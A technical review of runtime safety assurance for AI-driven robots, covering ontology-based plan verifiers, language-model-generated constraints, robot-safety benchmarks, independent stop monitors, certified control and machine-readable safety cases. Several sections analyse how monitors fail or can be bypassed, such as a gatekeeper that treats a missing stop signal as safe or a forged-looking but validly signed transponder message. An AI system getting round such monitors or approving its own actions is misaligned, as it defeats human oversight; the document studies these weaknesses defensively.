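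That last check matters because an expert can approve a rule that matches its source but still works badly. One of the 92 axioms treats ammonia near bleach as a toxic gas hazard. As written, it applies even to two closed bottles under a sink, although gas forms only when the contents mix. Since the verifier also counts hazards that were already present, those bottles would block almost every plan in that kitchen. The experts spent about three and a half minutes on each axiom, which is enough time to compare it with a sentence in a document but hardly enough to work out how it interacts with a hundred others.

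### Results in the simulated kitchen

Wu and colleagues tested VIRF on 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of safe and unsafe household tasks for simulated robots. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the plans. The table compares VIRF with three simplified versions of it and four planners without its loop.

| Method | Plans with a hazardous action (%) | Goals met (%) | Unsafe tasks not rejected (%) | Safe tasks rejected (%) |
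|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 32.7 | 16.5 |
| Planner that reasons step by step | 9.8 | 59.1 | 35.4 | 14.4 |
| Planner with all the rules as text | 0.9 | 70.5 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Step-by-step planner with one diagnostic report | 0.0 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| VIRF without explanations | 0.0 | 63.4 | 15.9 | 33.0 |
| VIRF with document-derived axioms only | 11.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
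| VIRF with hand-written rules only | 1.0 | 70.4 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| VIRF | 0.0 | 77.3 | 12.1 | 20.2 |

VIRF produced no hazardous plans and met 77.3% of the goals, compared with 9.8% and 59.1% for the planner that reasons step by step. Part of the advantage in goals probably comes from better information, because VIRF used a description of each kitchen that a person had checked, which the planners without its loop lacked. VIRF without explanations is a fairer comparison, since it had the same description and rules but gave the language model no feedback except that its plan was invalid. It met 63.4% of the goals and wrongly rejected a third of the safe tasks. Explaining the hazard therefore substantially increased how much work the robot got done.

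The rules did more than the loop to prevent hazards. A planner that simply received all the rules as text wrote hazardous plans for about two of 210 tasks (0.9%), too few to distinguish reliably from zero. The planner with one diagnostic report also reached 0%, but it received the report only on tasks where it had failed, including safe tasks that it had wrongly refused. A robot working in a kitchen would have nobody to point out those refusals. Still, VIRF needed only 1.1 rounds of correction on average, so one good explanation is usually enough.

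The document-derived axioms did almost nothing for the score. On their own, they left 11.0% of plans hazardous, hardly fewer than no check at all, whereas the hand-written rules alone left 1.0%. The benchmark explains much of this. About 45% of its hazards come from simple actions, mainly throwing, breaking, dropping and dirtying things, and four of the hand-written rules declare exactly those actions dangerous. Another forbids a tomato in a running coffee machine. One even bars the robot from slicing while it is holding a knife, because the simulator does not allow it. Wu and colleagues describe these rules as general common sense, but several of them fit this simulator much better than they fit a real kitchen. (They count 13 such rules in one place and announce 30 in another, where they list 23.)

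The documents cover hazards that the simulator cannot reproduce. Over a quarter of the 92 axioms concern food safety or chemicals, but the simulator has no raw meat or children. Three extra scenarios with computer-generated pictures show how such axioms could help, for example when a user asks the robot to pour water into hot oil. However, the plans in two of the three are labelled "expected". The value of the document-derived axioms therefore remains largely untested.

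Even if the 210 tasks were a random sample, a result of 0% would be consistent with a true hazard rate of up to about 1.4%. The team had also corrected the benchmark, partly for good reasons, such as tasks that mentioned missing objects. But it also relabelled some tasks as unsafe, including all those that put a whole potato or tomato in a microwave, so the same people wrote both the rules and some of the labels used to test them.

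With a weaker language model, Qwen-72B, VIRF still produced hazardous plans in 1.3% of cases. The verifier rejects every plan in which it finds a hazard, so those plans probably contained hazards that the rules did not cover and that Gemini's plans happened not to contain. If so, Gemini's 0% rate depends on the planner as well as the rules, and a new version of the planner could change it. An even smaller model, Qwen-7B, also reached 0%, but it rejected 97.9% of the safe tasks and met no goals.

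VIRF produced a plan for 12.1% of the tasks it should have refused. None of these plans counted as hazardous, perhaps because the language model found something harmless to do instead. VIRF also rejected a fifth of the safe tasks, more than the step-by-step planner did. Overcautious rules may be one reason. For example, one rule treats a microwave containing a mug as dangerous even when the microwave is off, and another does the same for a kettle on a stove.

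### Constraints that the model supplies itself

The alternative is to skip the ontology and let a language model state what is dangerous. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, did this for a robot arm on a table. Cameras first build a labelled three-dimensional map. The language model, GPT-4o, then receives the name of the object in the robot's hand and the names of the objects around it, and answers three kinds of question:

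- Where must the held object not go? A cup of water must not pass above a laptop.
- Should the robot approach a particular object more slowly?
- Must the held object stay upright?

Software turns the forbidden places into regions of space, such as a column above the laptop, and a control barrier function keeps the hand out of them. If the hand is holding a dry sponge instead, it may pass over the laptop. The rule about staying upright is weaker because it penalizes tilting without forbidding it.

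Brunke and colleagues compared the model's answers with a list of more than 50 constraints. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of them, but only 29% of its proposals were correct. When they asked about each pair of objects separately, it found 99%, and 60% of its proposals were correct. The other 40% were unnecessary restrictions. The 99% is probably too high, because the team adjusted the wording of the questions until the answers were accurate enough.

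In 40 trajectories in which a person steered the arm, the filter prevented every violation. Without the semantic constraints, an arm carrying water near books was in violation 65% of the time. But a violation meant breaking a constraint that the language model had generated. The result shows that the filter enforces those constraints, but a hazard that the model missed would not have counted. The scenes were also static. In a real kitchen, the filter kept a metal cup out of a microwave. VIRF's rule is more precise because it allows metal in a microwave that is off, but a person had to write that rule.

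Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues went further in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) with CORE, a system that infers rules from what the robot sees as it moves. It uses a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. The robot starts with only a general instruction to behave safely. If its camera shows a wet-floor sign or a row of traffic cones, the model can declare the area around the sign or between the cones unsafe. Other software finds the sign or cones in the image and marks the unsafe area on a map, and a barrier function keeps the robot out.

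| Source of the rules | Unsafe tasks stopped in simulation (%) | Safe tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A person who knew the site | 96.6 | 100 |
| CORE, from camera images | 93.3 | 96.6 |
| A language model, before deployment and without seeing the site | 16.6 | 93.3 |
| None, obstacle avoidance only | 0 | 100 |

The 93.3% comes from six unsafe tasks, each repeated five times, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of hazards. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of both safe and unsafe tasks. Most failures occurred because it put the forbidden area in the wrong place or misidentified an object.

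Knowledge of the site explains the large gap between 93.3% and 16.6%. The fixed rules in the third row came from a model that had never seen the site, while rules from a person who knew it did slightly better than CORE. The owner of a warehouse or a chemical plant can supply that knowledge before the robot starts, so fixed rules can still work there, and CORE's advantage is in places that nobody could describe in advance.

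Speed is a further problem. The vision-language model takes 4.1 seconds to interpret an image, during which a robot moving at half a metre a second travels about two metres. Some failures in the simulation occurred because the correct rule arrived too late. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will stay out of unsafe areas on at least 90% of its trips. The guarantee depends on how reliably the model detects such areas, which they estimated from 100 images of their own test sites. Even if the estimate holds elsewhere, the guarantee allows failures on up to one trip in ten, which is far too many for a robot that works among people.

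### Benchmarks for physical common sense

Methods like these depend on how much knowledge of physical danger the model encodes. Google DeepMind has developed a series of benchmarks, ASIMOV, to measure this. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also presents a method for generating a robot "constitution" of written rules from examples of undesirable situations.

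Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, partly based on injury reports from American hospitals. It has three parts:

- **Text.** In 319 written scenarios, the model has to name the likeliest injury and judge whether an action would make it more or less likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging actions was about 74%.
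- **Video.** In 287 short generated videos, the model has to recognise the danger and find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury. GPT-5 was 40 percentage points less accurate at recognising risks here than in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the right moment in 56% of videos.
- **Limits of the robot.** In 164 pictures, the model has to point to the objects that a particular robot may handle, given a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

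The third part is the closest to certification because it concerns the limits of a specific machine. An ontology's reasoner could easily compare a weight with a limit, but the model would still have to estimate the weight from the picture. Further training also helps, as a version of Gemini for robots broke fewer rules than any of the other models after training on only 200 more examples.

Those scores date from September 2025, and newer models may well do much better. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby, but the announcement gives no scores. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports "significant gains" on semantic safety in its summary of the model. The release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when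 it is unsure. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a separate group, describe a newer benchmark in *EmbodiSafety*. It has 1,092 tasks that concern a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. They argue that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and responds safely.

A high benchmark score would still not show that a given robot is safe at a given site. *ARC* (2026) makes this objection to ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model's behaviour but does not determine what a particular robot is authorised to do in a particular place. The paper promotes its own scheme for determining this, but the objection is sound. A benchmark score is an average over many situations, and an assessor needs to know about the ones this robot will meet.

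### Breadth of knowledge and the ability to check it

Language models cover far more hazards than anyone has written down as axioms. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cat in a microwave. A reasoner flags this only if some axiom covers living things in microwaves, whereas almost any language model would flag it. However, an assessor can read VIRF's 114 axioms, argue about each one and test what follows from them. Nobody can list what a language model has learned, and its answers may change with the wording of the question, as they did for the robot arm, or with the next update.

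A rule that a model generates while the robot is operating also lacks the assessors' approval. That matters less if the rule only adds a restriction. If the assessors allow the robot to cross a corridor and the new rule forbids it because of a wet-floor sign, the robot stays within its approved limits. But CORE's model also labels areas as safe, and a robot that relied on such a label to enter a place the assessors had not allowed would be approving itself.

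A robot could therefore use the approved axioms to determine what it may do, and the language model only to add restrictions. The robot would leave a good deal of work undone if the model added two unnecessary restrictions for every three useful ones, as happened with the robot arm. An added restriction can also conflict with an approved one, for example by barring the only space into which the robot could back away from a person, and the approved one would then have to take priority. Engineers could review the restrictions that the model adds most often and turn the useful ones into axioms for the assessors to approve.

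## When the facts, the rules or the response are wrong

Approved axioms protect people only if the robot applies them to correct facts, finishes reasoning in time and can respond safely to what it finds. The argument for run-time self-certification has a premise for each condition, and any one can fail while the others hold. For example, a robot with excellent rules may mistake a worker for a machine, or it may detect a hazard correctly but stop somewhere unsafe.

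### False facts that contradict nothing

VIRF, the system that checks a language model's kitchen plans, produced no hazardous plans in its main test, but it worked from facts that a person had corrected. For each kitchen, Wu and colleagues ran their vision software on three to five pictures, merged the results with a script and had an expert remove the remaining errors. This was a sensible way to test the reasoning on its own, but a robot in a real kitchen would have only the vision software.

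The team tested that software separately on 30 simulated scenes. A vision-language model finds the objects, describes the material and state of each one from a cropped picture, and then lists how the objects are arranged. The software's F1 score, measured against the simulator's list of objects, was 76.3%, compared with 35.8% for a version that used a separate object detector. F1 combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of actual objects that the software found. If each label independently had a 76.3% chance of being right, a plan involving four objects would have all four right only about a third of the time. The score covers only object names, whereas many of VIRF's hazard rules depend on materials, states and positions.

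Processing a scene took 168 seconds on average, so the check starts from information that is almost three minutes old. Wu and colleagues accept the delay because they consider a missed object much worse than an invented one. The robot may correct an invented object later, but the verifier cannot detect a hazard involving an object missing from the fact base. However, the F1 score weights the two errors equally, and the paper doesn't report them separately. Newer vision models may well be faster and more accurate than Gemini 2.5, which this test used, but some errors will remain, and it matters whether the reasoner can detect them.

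To find out, the team edited the facts of three scenes:

- In a microwave task, a plate was both plastic and metallic.
- In a cleaning task, the chemical composition of a spray bottle was "unknown".
- In a task to slice a tomato, the knife was missing from the fact base.

In every trial, VIRF asked the user or rejected the task. But software can easily detect the errors in these trials, which were a contradiction, an explicit "unknown" and a missing tool that the plan needed. None of the scenes contained a false statement that was plausible and consistent with everything else. Wu and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which a vision model confuses glass with clear plastic. In VIRF's soup example, the corrected plan heats the soup in a glass bowl. If the bowl is really plastic and unsuitable for a microwave, the fact base is still consistent and the plan passes. It would also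 pass if the software had overlooked a metal spoon in the bowl, because the plan doesn't need the spoon.

Wu and colleagues (the other team of that name) tested a more dangerous mistake in OntoCBF, their warehouse system that turns distance rules into limits on acceleration. In each of 100 simulated runs, they gave the worker closest to a robot a faulty transponder, which reported for three seconds that the worker was also a rover. The ontology does not allow anything to be both a person and a rover, so the fact base became contradictory. Any statement follows logically from a contradiction, including that each robot is near itself and must stay 0.3 metres away from itself.

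When the controller used the new label without checking it, people and robots came too close in 60 of the 100 runs, either during the fault or in the two seconds after it. With the consistency check on, the reasoner detected all 100 faults. OntoCBF then returned to the last consistent facts and braked the whole team until the contradiction disappeared, which left violations in 4 runs. The robots made 9.90 deliveries per run instead of 10.68, a 7% loss, roughly as expected from standing still for 3 seconds out of 40.

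Now suppose the transponder replaces the worker's label instead of adding a second one. The fact base then describes the worker only as a rover. No axiom forbids that, so the reasoner reports no contradiction and the team doesn't brake. The table shows what changes when a ground carrier meets the worker head-on, each moving at 0.8 m/s.

| | Worker labelled as a person | Worker labelled as a rover |
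|---|---|---|
| Distance the carrier must keep | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| Braking the formula counts on | 0.5 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² |
| Distance at which the carrier must start to slow down | 3.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Distance its load of chemicals must keep | 2.0 m | No rule |

The braking value causes most of the error. The formula no longer allows for the worker speeding up, and it adds a rover's braking of 1.2 m/s² to the carrier's own 1 m/s², although the worker doesn't brake. At a closing speed of 1.6 m/s, the carrier would need 1.28 metres to stop the approach with its own braking, and it has 0.9. The controller would have the same wrong information as in the runs where it trusted the label, so 60 violations in 100 runs is a reasonable estimate.

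Engineers can turn some of these silent errors into contradictions by adding a second source. If a camera classifies the worker as a person while the transponder reports a rover, the reasoner can detect the conflict. This helps only to the extent that the sources fail independently. Suppose each mislabels one person in 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong about the same person once in a million cases. If one error in ten has a cause that affects both, such as a configuration file with the wrong list of classes, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. The second source also makes the team brake more often, because an error in either source now triggers braking.

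The robot's own history is another source of evidence. The robot classified the worker as a person a moment ago, and a person cannot become a rover, but OntoCBF's check uses only the current facts and would not detect the change. An engineer could add a rule that an object keeps its class for as long as the robot tracks it, although this would miss a worker who was mislabelled from the start. *Certified Control* mentions related work on "reasonableness monitors", which use an ontology to reject absurd perceptions such as a mailbox crossing the street. A rover driving through a warehouse is plausible, so such a monitor would probably not reject the wrong label.

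### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Correct facts don't help if no axiom covers the danger. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VIRF guarantees only that a plan complies with a given set of rules, and they warn that the word "verifiable" could lead users to trust the robot too much and remove human supervision. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots that predict the results of their actions with a learned model. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, they point out that calibrating the model's probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. If a model has no variable for a wet floor, adjusting its probabilities will not make it predict a slip.

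General rules reduce the problem. VIRF's ontology assigns properties to materials and bases its rules on those properties. A rule against conductive objects near a live appliance therefore covers a metal screwdriver in a workshop, even if nobody thought of screwdrivers, provided that the vision software recognises the metal. But a general rule covers new objects only for the kind of harm it describes. The conductivity rule wouldn't help if the screwdriver's plastic handle were melting on a hot plate.

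Even when the rules are correct, a robot may not be able to tell what it is looking at. In OntoCBF, an object whose class is known only as "entity" gets no distance rule. The logic derives more restrictions as it receives more facts, so fewer rules apply when the robot knows less about an object. Wu and colleagues suggest treating every unidentified object as a person. The software that builds the fact base would have to do this, because an OWL reasoner can't draw a conclusion from the absence of a label.

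| What the robot doesn't know | Default that ignores the danger | Default that assumes it | Cost of assuming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an object in the warehouse is | No distance rule | Treat it as a person | Not measured |
| What a load contains | Keep it 0.8 m from people | Keep it 2 m from people | A third of the deliveries of ordinary loads |
| What an object in a running microwave is made of | Let the plan pass | Stop and ask the user | More questions, number not measured |

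The figure for loads comes from an experiment in which the controller treated every load as hazardous. In the original warehouse, the share of runs with a violation fell from 22% to 16%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the robots delivered only 66% as many ordinary loads. These robots already had correct information about their loads, so the experiment shows how much caution reduces deliveries but not its full benefit. The benefit is clearer from the hand-written table of distances, which treated unlisted loads as ordinary by default. That default failed in almost every run with chemicals.

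Even a cautious default, such as treating an unidentified object as a person, can be too lax. A ground robot has to stay half a metre from people but one metre from the centre of a restricted zone. If the object is an unmarked zone, the default allows the robot to come within half the required distance. The safe choice is to apply the strictest rule for anything the object could be, although the robot will then make even fewer deliveries.

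Asking a person has another drawback. VIRF's developers concede that a robot that constantly asks for help is a poor assistant, and that small vision errors are inevitable outside the simulator. They propose that the robot first consult a more powerful vision model or look at the object again, and ask the user only if that fails. People who get the same question twenty times a day are likely to start answering without looking, so asking less often could also improve their answers.

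A robot that certifies itself should use the cautious defaults, because a report of "within limits" is supposed to follow from what the robot knows. If the robot ignores unknowns, the report depends on what it failed to recognise. But no default helps against a hazard that nobody has written down among familiar objects, such as two cleaning products that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The best protection against such hazards is to approve the robot for conditions simple enough for people to examine thoroughly, like those at the fenced solar farm.

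### How far the robot moves while it reasons

A correct answer may still come too late. If a robot moves at speed v, waits for a time t and then brakes at rate a, it covers a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

before it stops. The robot in the earlier example braked at 1 m/s² and had 2 metres in which to stop, so with no delay it could approach at 2 m/s. The table shows what different delays do to that speed.

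| Process | Time | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s before braking | Highest speed that still allows a stop within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoCBF's reasoning and filter | 0.011 s | 0.02 m | 1.99 m/s |
| HermiT, a general OWL reasoner, on OntoCBF's facts | 0.33 s | 0.50 m | 1.70 m/s |
| VIRF's check of a whole plan | 3 s | 4.5 m | 0.61 m/s |
| VIRF's vision software | 168 s | 253 m | 0.01 m/s |

VIRF checks a plan before the robot moves, so its third column is better read as the distance a person could walk during the check. The 3 seconds may also be too low, since the paper's main results list 25.5 seconds as the time to check one plan. However, they also list 15.2 seconds for a planner that has no verifier, so the 25.5 seconds probably include the time the language model took to write the plan.

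Part of the gap between the two systems comes from the logic they use. OntoCBF's class axioms are simple enough to compile, but Wu and colleagues chose a more expressive version of OWL for VIRF because faster versions can't express conditions such as "sharp or hot" or "contains only non-flammable liquids". They also wanted a complete reasoner, one that finds every hazard that follows from the facts and axioms. Such a reasoner always finishes, but it may take far longer on some fact bases than on others. An assessor needs to know the longest possible time, and none of the figures in the table is a proven maximum.

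The usual solution is to divide the work between a slow reasoner and a fast controller. Ma and colleagues suggest running slow deliberation within a time limit while a fast controller keeps the robot under control, and OntoCBF divides the work between its reasoner and its filter in the same way. This approach is weakest between a change in the facts and the end of the reasoning, when the fast controller still enforces the old rules. If the new facts might tighten those rules, the robot should slow down until the reasoning finishes. It should also have a deadline, such as half a second, after which it treats a missing result as a failed check.

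### A separate safety system on a nuclear inspection robot

The mechanism that stops a robot has to work even when the rest of its software doesn't. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built such a safety system for inspections at nuclear sites and tested it on a Scout Mini, a four-wheeled AgileX robot. Ordinary navigation software locates the robot on a map, plans its route and sends speed commands. A separate program, the safety agent, enforces a single rule that the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Engineers in nuclear and chemical plants call a function like this a safety instrumented function.

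A small gatekeeper program sits between the navigation software and the motors. It normally passes the speed commands on unchanged. When the safety agent sends a stop signal, the gatekeeper replaces every command with zero speed.

Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that it has stopped. They also modelled the gatekeeper's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that the model outputs only zero speed while a stop request is in force and otherwise leaves commands unchanged. The gatekeeper on the robot is written in Python, so this second proof applies to it only if the model matches the Python code.

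In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety agent stopped it so often that the team changed the route planner's settings, and the agent still had to intervene several times afterwards. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report the number of runs. The frequent stops in simulation are good evidence that a robot with standard navigation software needs this kind of check.

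The proofs show less than the rule requires. The robot must stop immediately, but the model checker can't handle explicit times, so the proof shows only that the robot stops "eventually". A robot that hit a barrel and stopped a minute later would satisfy the property. The property is also about the agent's beliefs. In the published program, the agent adds the belief that it has stopped right after it sends the stop signal, without measuring its speed, so the property would hold for a robot with broken brakes. Reading the speed from the wheels would fix this.

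The rule's 5-centimetre distance is also very short. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within it only if it is moving at about 0.3 m/s or less, or 0.23 m/s or less if a tenth of a second passes before it brakes. The published code compares the 5 centimetres with the shortest lidar reading, which is measured from the sensor, so the actual clearance also depends on how far the robot's body extends beyond the sensor.

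A more serious weakness is that the gatekeeper passes commands on unless it receives a stop signal. If the safety agent crashes or loses its connection, no signal arrives, and the robot keeps driving without protection. The design treats a missing warning as a sign of safety, as with the unplugged crack detector. A safer gatekeeper would pass commands on only while it kept receiving fresh messages that the path was clear, and would stop the robot if those messages stopped.

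### When stopping is unsafe

Every response so far has been to stop, but Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, particularly near a hazardous location. If the robot halts beside a strong source of radiation, someone may have to go in and fetch it, even though the robot was sent to keep people out. The authors conclude that a full safety argument would have to define the safe states, the recovery procedures and the faults the system can tolerate.

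Other machines can't simply stop. *Certified Control* calls emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle ahead clearly unacceptable. According to Ma and colleagues, a humanoid robot carrying a heavy load on slippery ground may have to adjust its footing before it can wait safely, so the command to stand still requires a movement that depends on the load and the friction of the floor.

A semantic model can help with this by recording where, and in what condition, the robot may stop. The valve robot's model could mark corridors and doorways as places to leave before halting, and the planner could ensure that the robot always has enough charge and braking to reach an acceptable place. But this depends on the map, the robot's estimated position and its battery reading, any of which may be wrong. The robot therefore also needs a last resort that relies on as few facts as possible. For a slow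 wheeled robot, that is usually still an immediate stop and a call for help. Assessors would have to accept that it will occasionally stop in a bad place, and site managers would need a way to retrieve it.

### Why the monitor should be simple and independent

A monitor as complicated as the software it checks is likely to contain as many mistakes, and nobody can verify it. *Certified Control*, a proposal from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, illustrates the effort verification takes with seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. This kind of verification is infeasible for a whole self-driving system but realistic for a few hundred lines of code.

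Aircraft designers have long used this idea. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a second controller that keeps the aircraft within safe bounds, using the simpler control laws of the older 747. The Simplex architecture generalises this design. The simple controller takes over at the edge of the region from which it can still recover the system, which may be well inside the safe region. By that standard, the inspection robot's threshold should grow with its speed.

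A monitor's independence matters as much as its simplicity, because a fault that disables both the monitor and the robot's main software leaves no protection. Safe-ROS achieves some independence. Its safety agent is a Java program that runs outside the Robot Operating System, while the navigation software is written in Python and C++, so the two are unlikely to share a programming mistake. But they use the same lidar, computer and vehicle. If the lidar doesn't detect a glass door, neither program can react to it, and if the computer is overloaded, both may react late. Benjumea and colleagues regard separate computers and duplicate sensors as the goal.

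Separate sensors raise a problem of their own, because someone has to interpret their readings. *Certified Control* makes three demands on a monitor for a self-driving car:

- It should be **verifiable**, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It should be **honest**, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real safety risk.
- It should be **sound**, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions.

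The paper argues that a conventional monitor can't meet all three. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, is useful but not sound, since it may brake too late to prevent a crash. In falling snow, many lidar beams bounce off snowflakes close to the car. A simple monitor that brakes when a small share of the beams return early will brake for snow. If engineers raise the threshold, the monitor will miss a motorcycle. It needs sophisticated perception to tell the two apart, but then nobody can verify the monitor.

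Certified control leaves the difficult part to the main software, which must submit a certificate for each action. The certificate contains the proposed action and the sensor readings that support it. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can select readings but can't invent them. To drive straight ahead in snow, for example, it filters out the snowflakes and submits lidar points beyond the stopping distance. The monitor checks that these points span the whole lane with no gap larger than a set size. If the main software can't produce enough points, the monitor treats the missing evidence as a sign of danger and rejects the action, which is the opposite of the gatekeeper's default.

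The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. The researchers then misconfigured the filter so that it also removed thin plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The certificate therefore lacked the points on the cables, and the monitor found the gap and prevented the car from driving on. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificate, and a check took tens of milliseconds.

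With the settings in the paper, the monitor can rule out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour, it can rule out only obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes cars but not motorcycles. A stricter setting would need more points and more time. The method was also less convincing for lane markings, whose meaning is only conventional. The monitor rejected a correct lane because its paint had faded. A check took 0.18 seconds, which the authors consider too slow for a production car.

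This difficulty is greater for semantic rules. Lidar points can show that a space is empty, but they can't identify an object in it, and the paper concedes that its monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. Such a monitor could stop a warehouse robot from hitting anything, but it couldn't enforce a rule that chemicals stay 2 metres from people, because that requires knowing what is a person and what is a chemical. An engineer could have the monitor apply the strictest distance to every object unless the main software submitted signed evidence for a shorter one, such as a message from another robot's transponder. This would protect an unlabelled worker, though it would also slow work around shelves and boxes. It would not protect the worker with the faulty transponder, because the transponder's false message would carry a valid signature.

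## Safety arguments that a machine can read and update

A monitor can stop a robot that has driven onto a wet floor, but engineers still have to work out how much of its safety approval the water affects. To do this, they need the safety case, which links each claim about the robot to evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who are building tools for this work, say that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. If the safety case were a semantic model, a program could trace how a changed fact affects its claims.

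### A small argument about the valve robot

Many engineers draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence, such as a test report. Context sets the scope of a claim or explains its terms. An assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a claim or strategy. Here is an invented argument for the robot that photographs valves in a chemical plant.

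| Label | Element | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The robot injures nobody on its nightly round. | – |
| C1 | Context | The round covers the ground-floor corridors. | G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each known hazard. | G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | The assessors know all the hazards. | S1 |
| G2 | Goal | The robot does not run into anyone. | S1 |
| G3 | Goal | The battery does not catch fire. | S1 |
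| G4 | Goal | The robot detects anyone within 2 metres. | G2 |
| G5 | Goal | The robot stops within half a metre. | G2 |
| A2 | Assumption | The floor is dry. | G5 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Battery test report | G3 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Detection test report | G4 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Braking test report | G5 |

Whoever writes this argument asserts that G4 and G5 together are enough to establish G2. The notation records this assertion but does not prove it. It does rule out circular arguments, since no goal may support itself, even through other goals.

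A pipe leaks and floods the corridor, which makes assumption A2 false. The braking tests took place on a dry floor, so they no longer support G5. G2 depends on G5, and G1 depends on G2, so both lose their support too. G3 and G4 are still supported, so nobody has to repeat the battery or detection tests.

In GSN, an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached. If "the floor is dry" had been attached to G1, the flood would have cast doubt on the claim about the battery as well. Applying an assumption too narrowly is more dangerous. Suppose the robot detects people with a laser scanner that reflections from water can disrupt. G4 then also depends on a dry floor, but nobody recorded that, so G4 appears unaffected by the flood.

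### The notation as an ontology

Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, translated the GSN standard into OWL. They went through the whole document three times and ended up with 468 OWL assertions and 58 SWRL rules. Goals, strategies and the other elements are classes, and "supported by" and "in context of" are relations. One of the rules, slightly simplified, deals with failed assumptions:

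Assumption(a) ∧ valid(a, false) ∧ inContextOf(g, a) ⇒ valid(g, false)

If a is the dry-floor assumption and g is G5, the reasoner marks G5 as invalid as soon as someone marks the assumption as invalid. Only invalidity spreads through the argument this way. When the floor dries and the reasoner runs again, it no longer derives that G5 is invalid, but it doesn't derive that G5 is valid either, so someone has to confirm that it is.

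Another rule has the same form but uses "true" instead of "valid", so a false assumption makes the goal false. Rushby noted that a requirement may still hold when an assumption behind it fails, so this rule infers too much. If engineers later test the robot on a wet floor and it passes, they will have good evidence for a goal that the rule has marked as false.

The ontology also lets people query an argument. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues wrote database queries for 15 questions that engineers, domain experts and auditors might have, such as which of the lowest goals lack evidence and which evidence is more than 180 days old. They also ran a program that looks for common design mistakes in ontologies, and a reasoner found no contradiction in a representative fact base. These checks are good evidence that the translation is coherent and that people can use it to answer questions about an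 argument's structure. They do not show whether engineers who use the ontology maintain an argument faster or with fewer mistakes, and the worked example concerns attacks on language models, not a robot.

A more basic limit is that OntoGSN stores the text of each element as a plain string, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues do not check what it means. A reasoner therefore cannot connect "the floor is dry" with a reading from a water sensor until an engineer adds that link. It also cannot determine whether evidence is relevant. If Sn3 referred to an unrelated document, a search for goals without evidence would still not flag G5.

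A reviewer who notices the menu can record an objection to it. The documentation by Bueno Momčilović (2025), last revised in January 2026, includes a relation for challenging any element, as well as flags that mark elements as in doubt or defeated.

### Operating conditions and confidence scores

A dry floor is part of the robot's operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, traffic and use for which its makers designed it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, put this domain, a GSN argument and a model of confidence into one ontology. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. The method has five steps:

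1. Engineers list the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and the kinds of condition that each depends on, such as weather and light.
2. They analyse how a collision could come about and find measurable conditions that contribute to it. Fog can hide a pedestrian, for example, and a wet surface can lengthen braking.
3. They divide each condition into bands. Heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour.
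4. They turn the chain of causes into a Bayesian network, a graph of events with a table of probabilities for each.
5. As the car drives, software enters the current conditions into the network and calculates a confidence score for the evidence in the safety argument.

The causal analysis gives engineers a reason to include fog and a way to connect it to a particular claim, which a list of weather limits would not connect it to. Unlike a test report, which is fixed, the score can then fall as the fog thickens.

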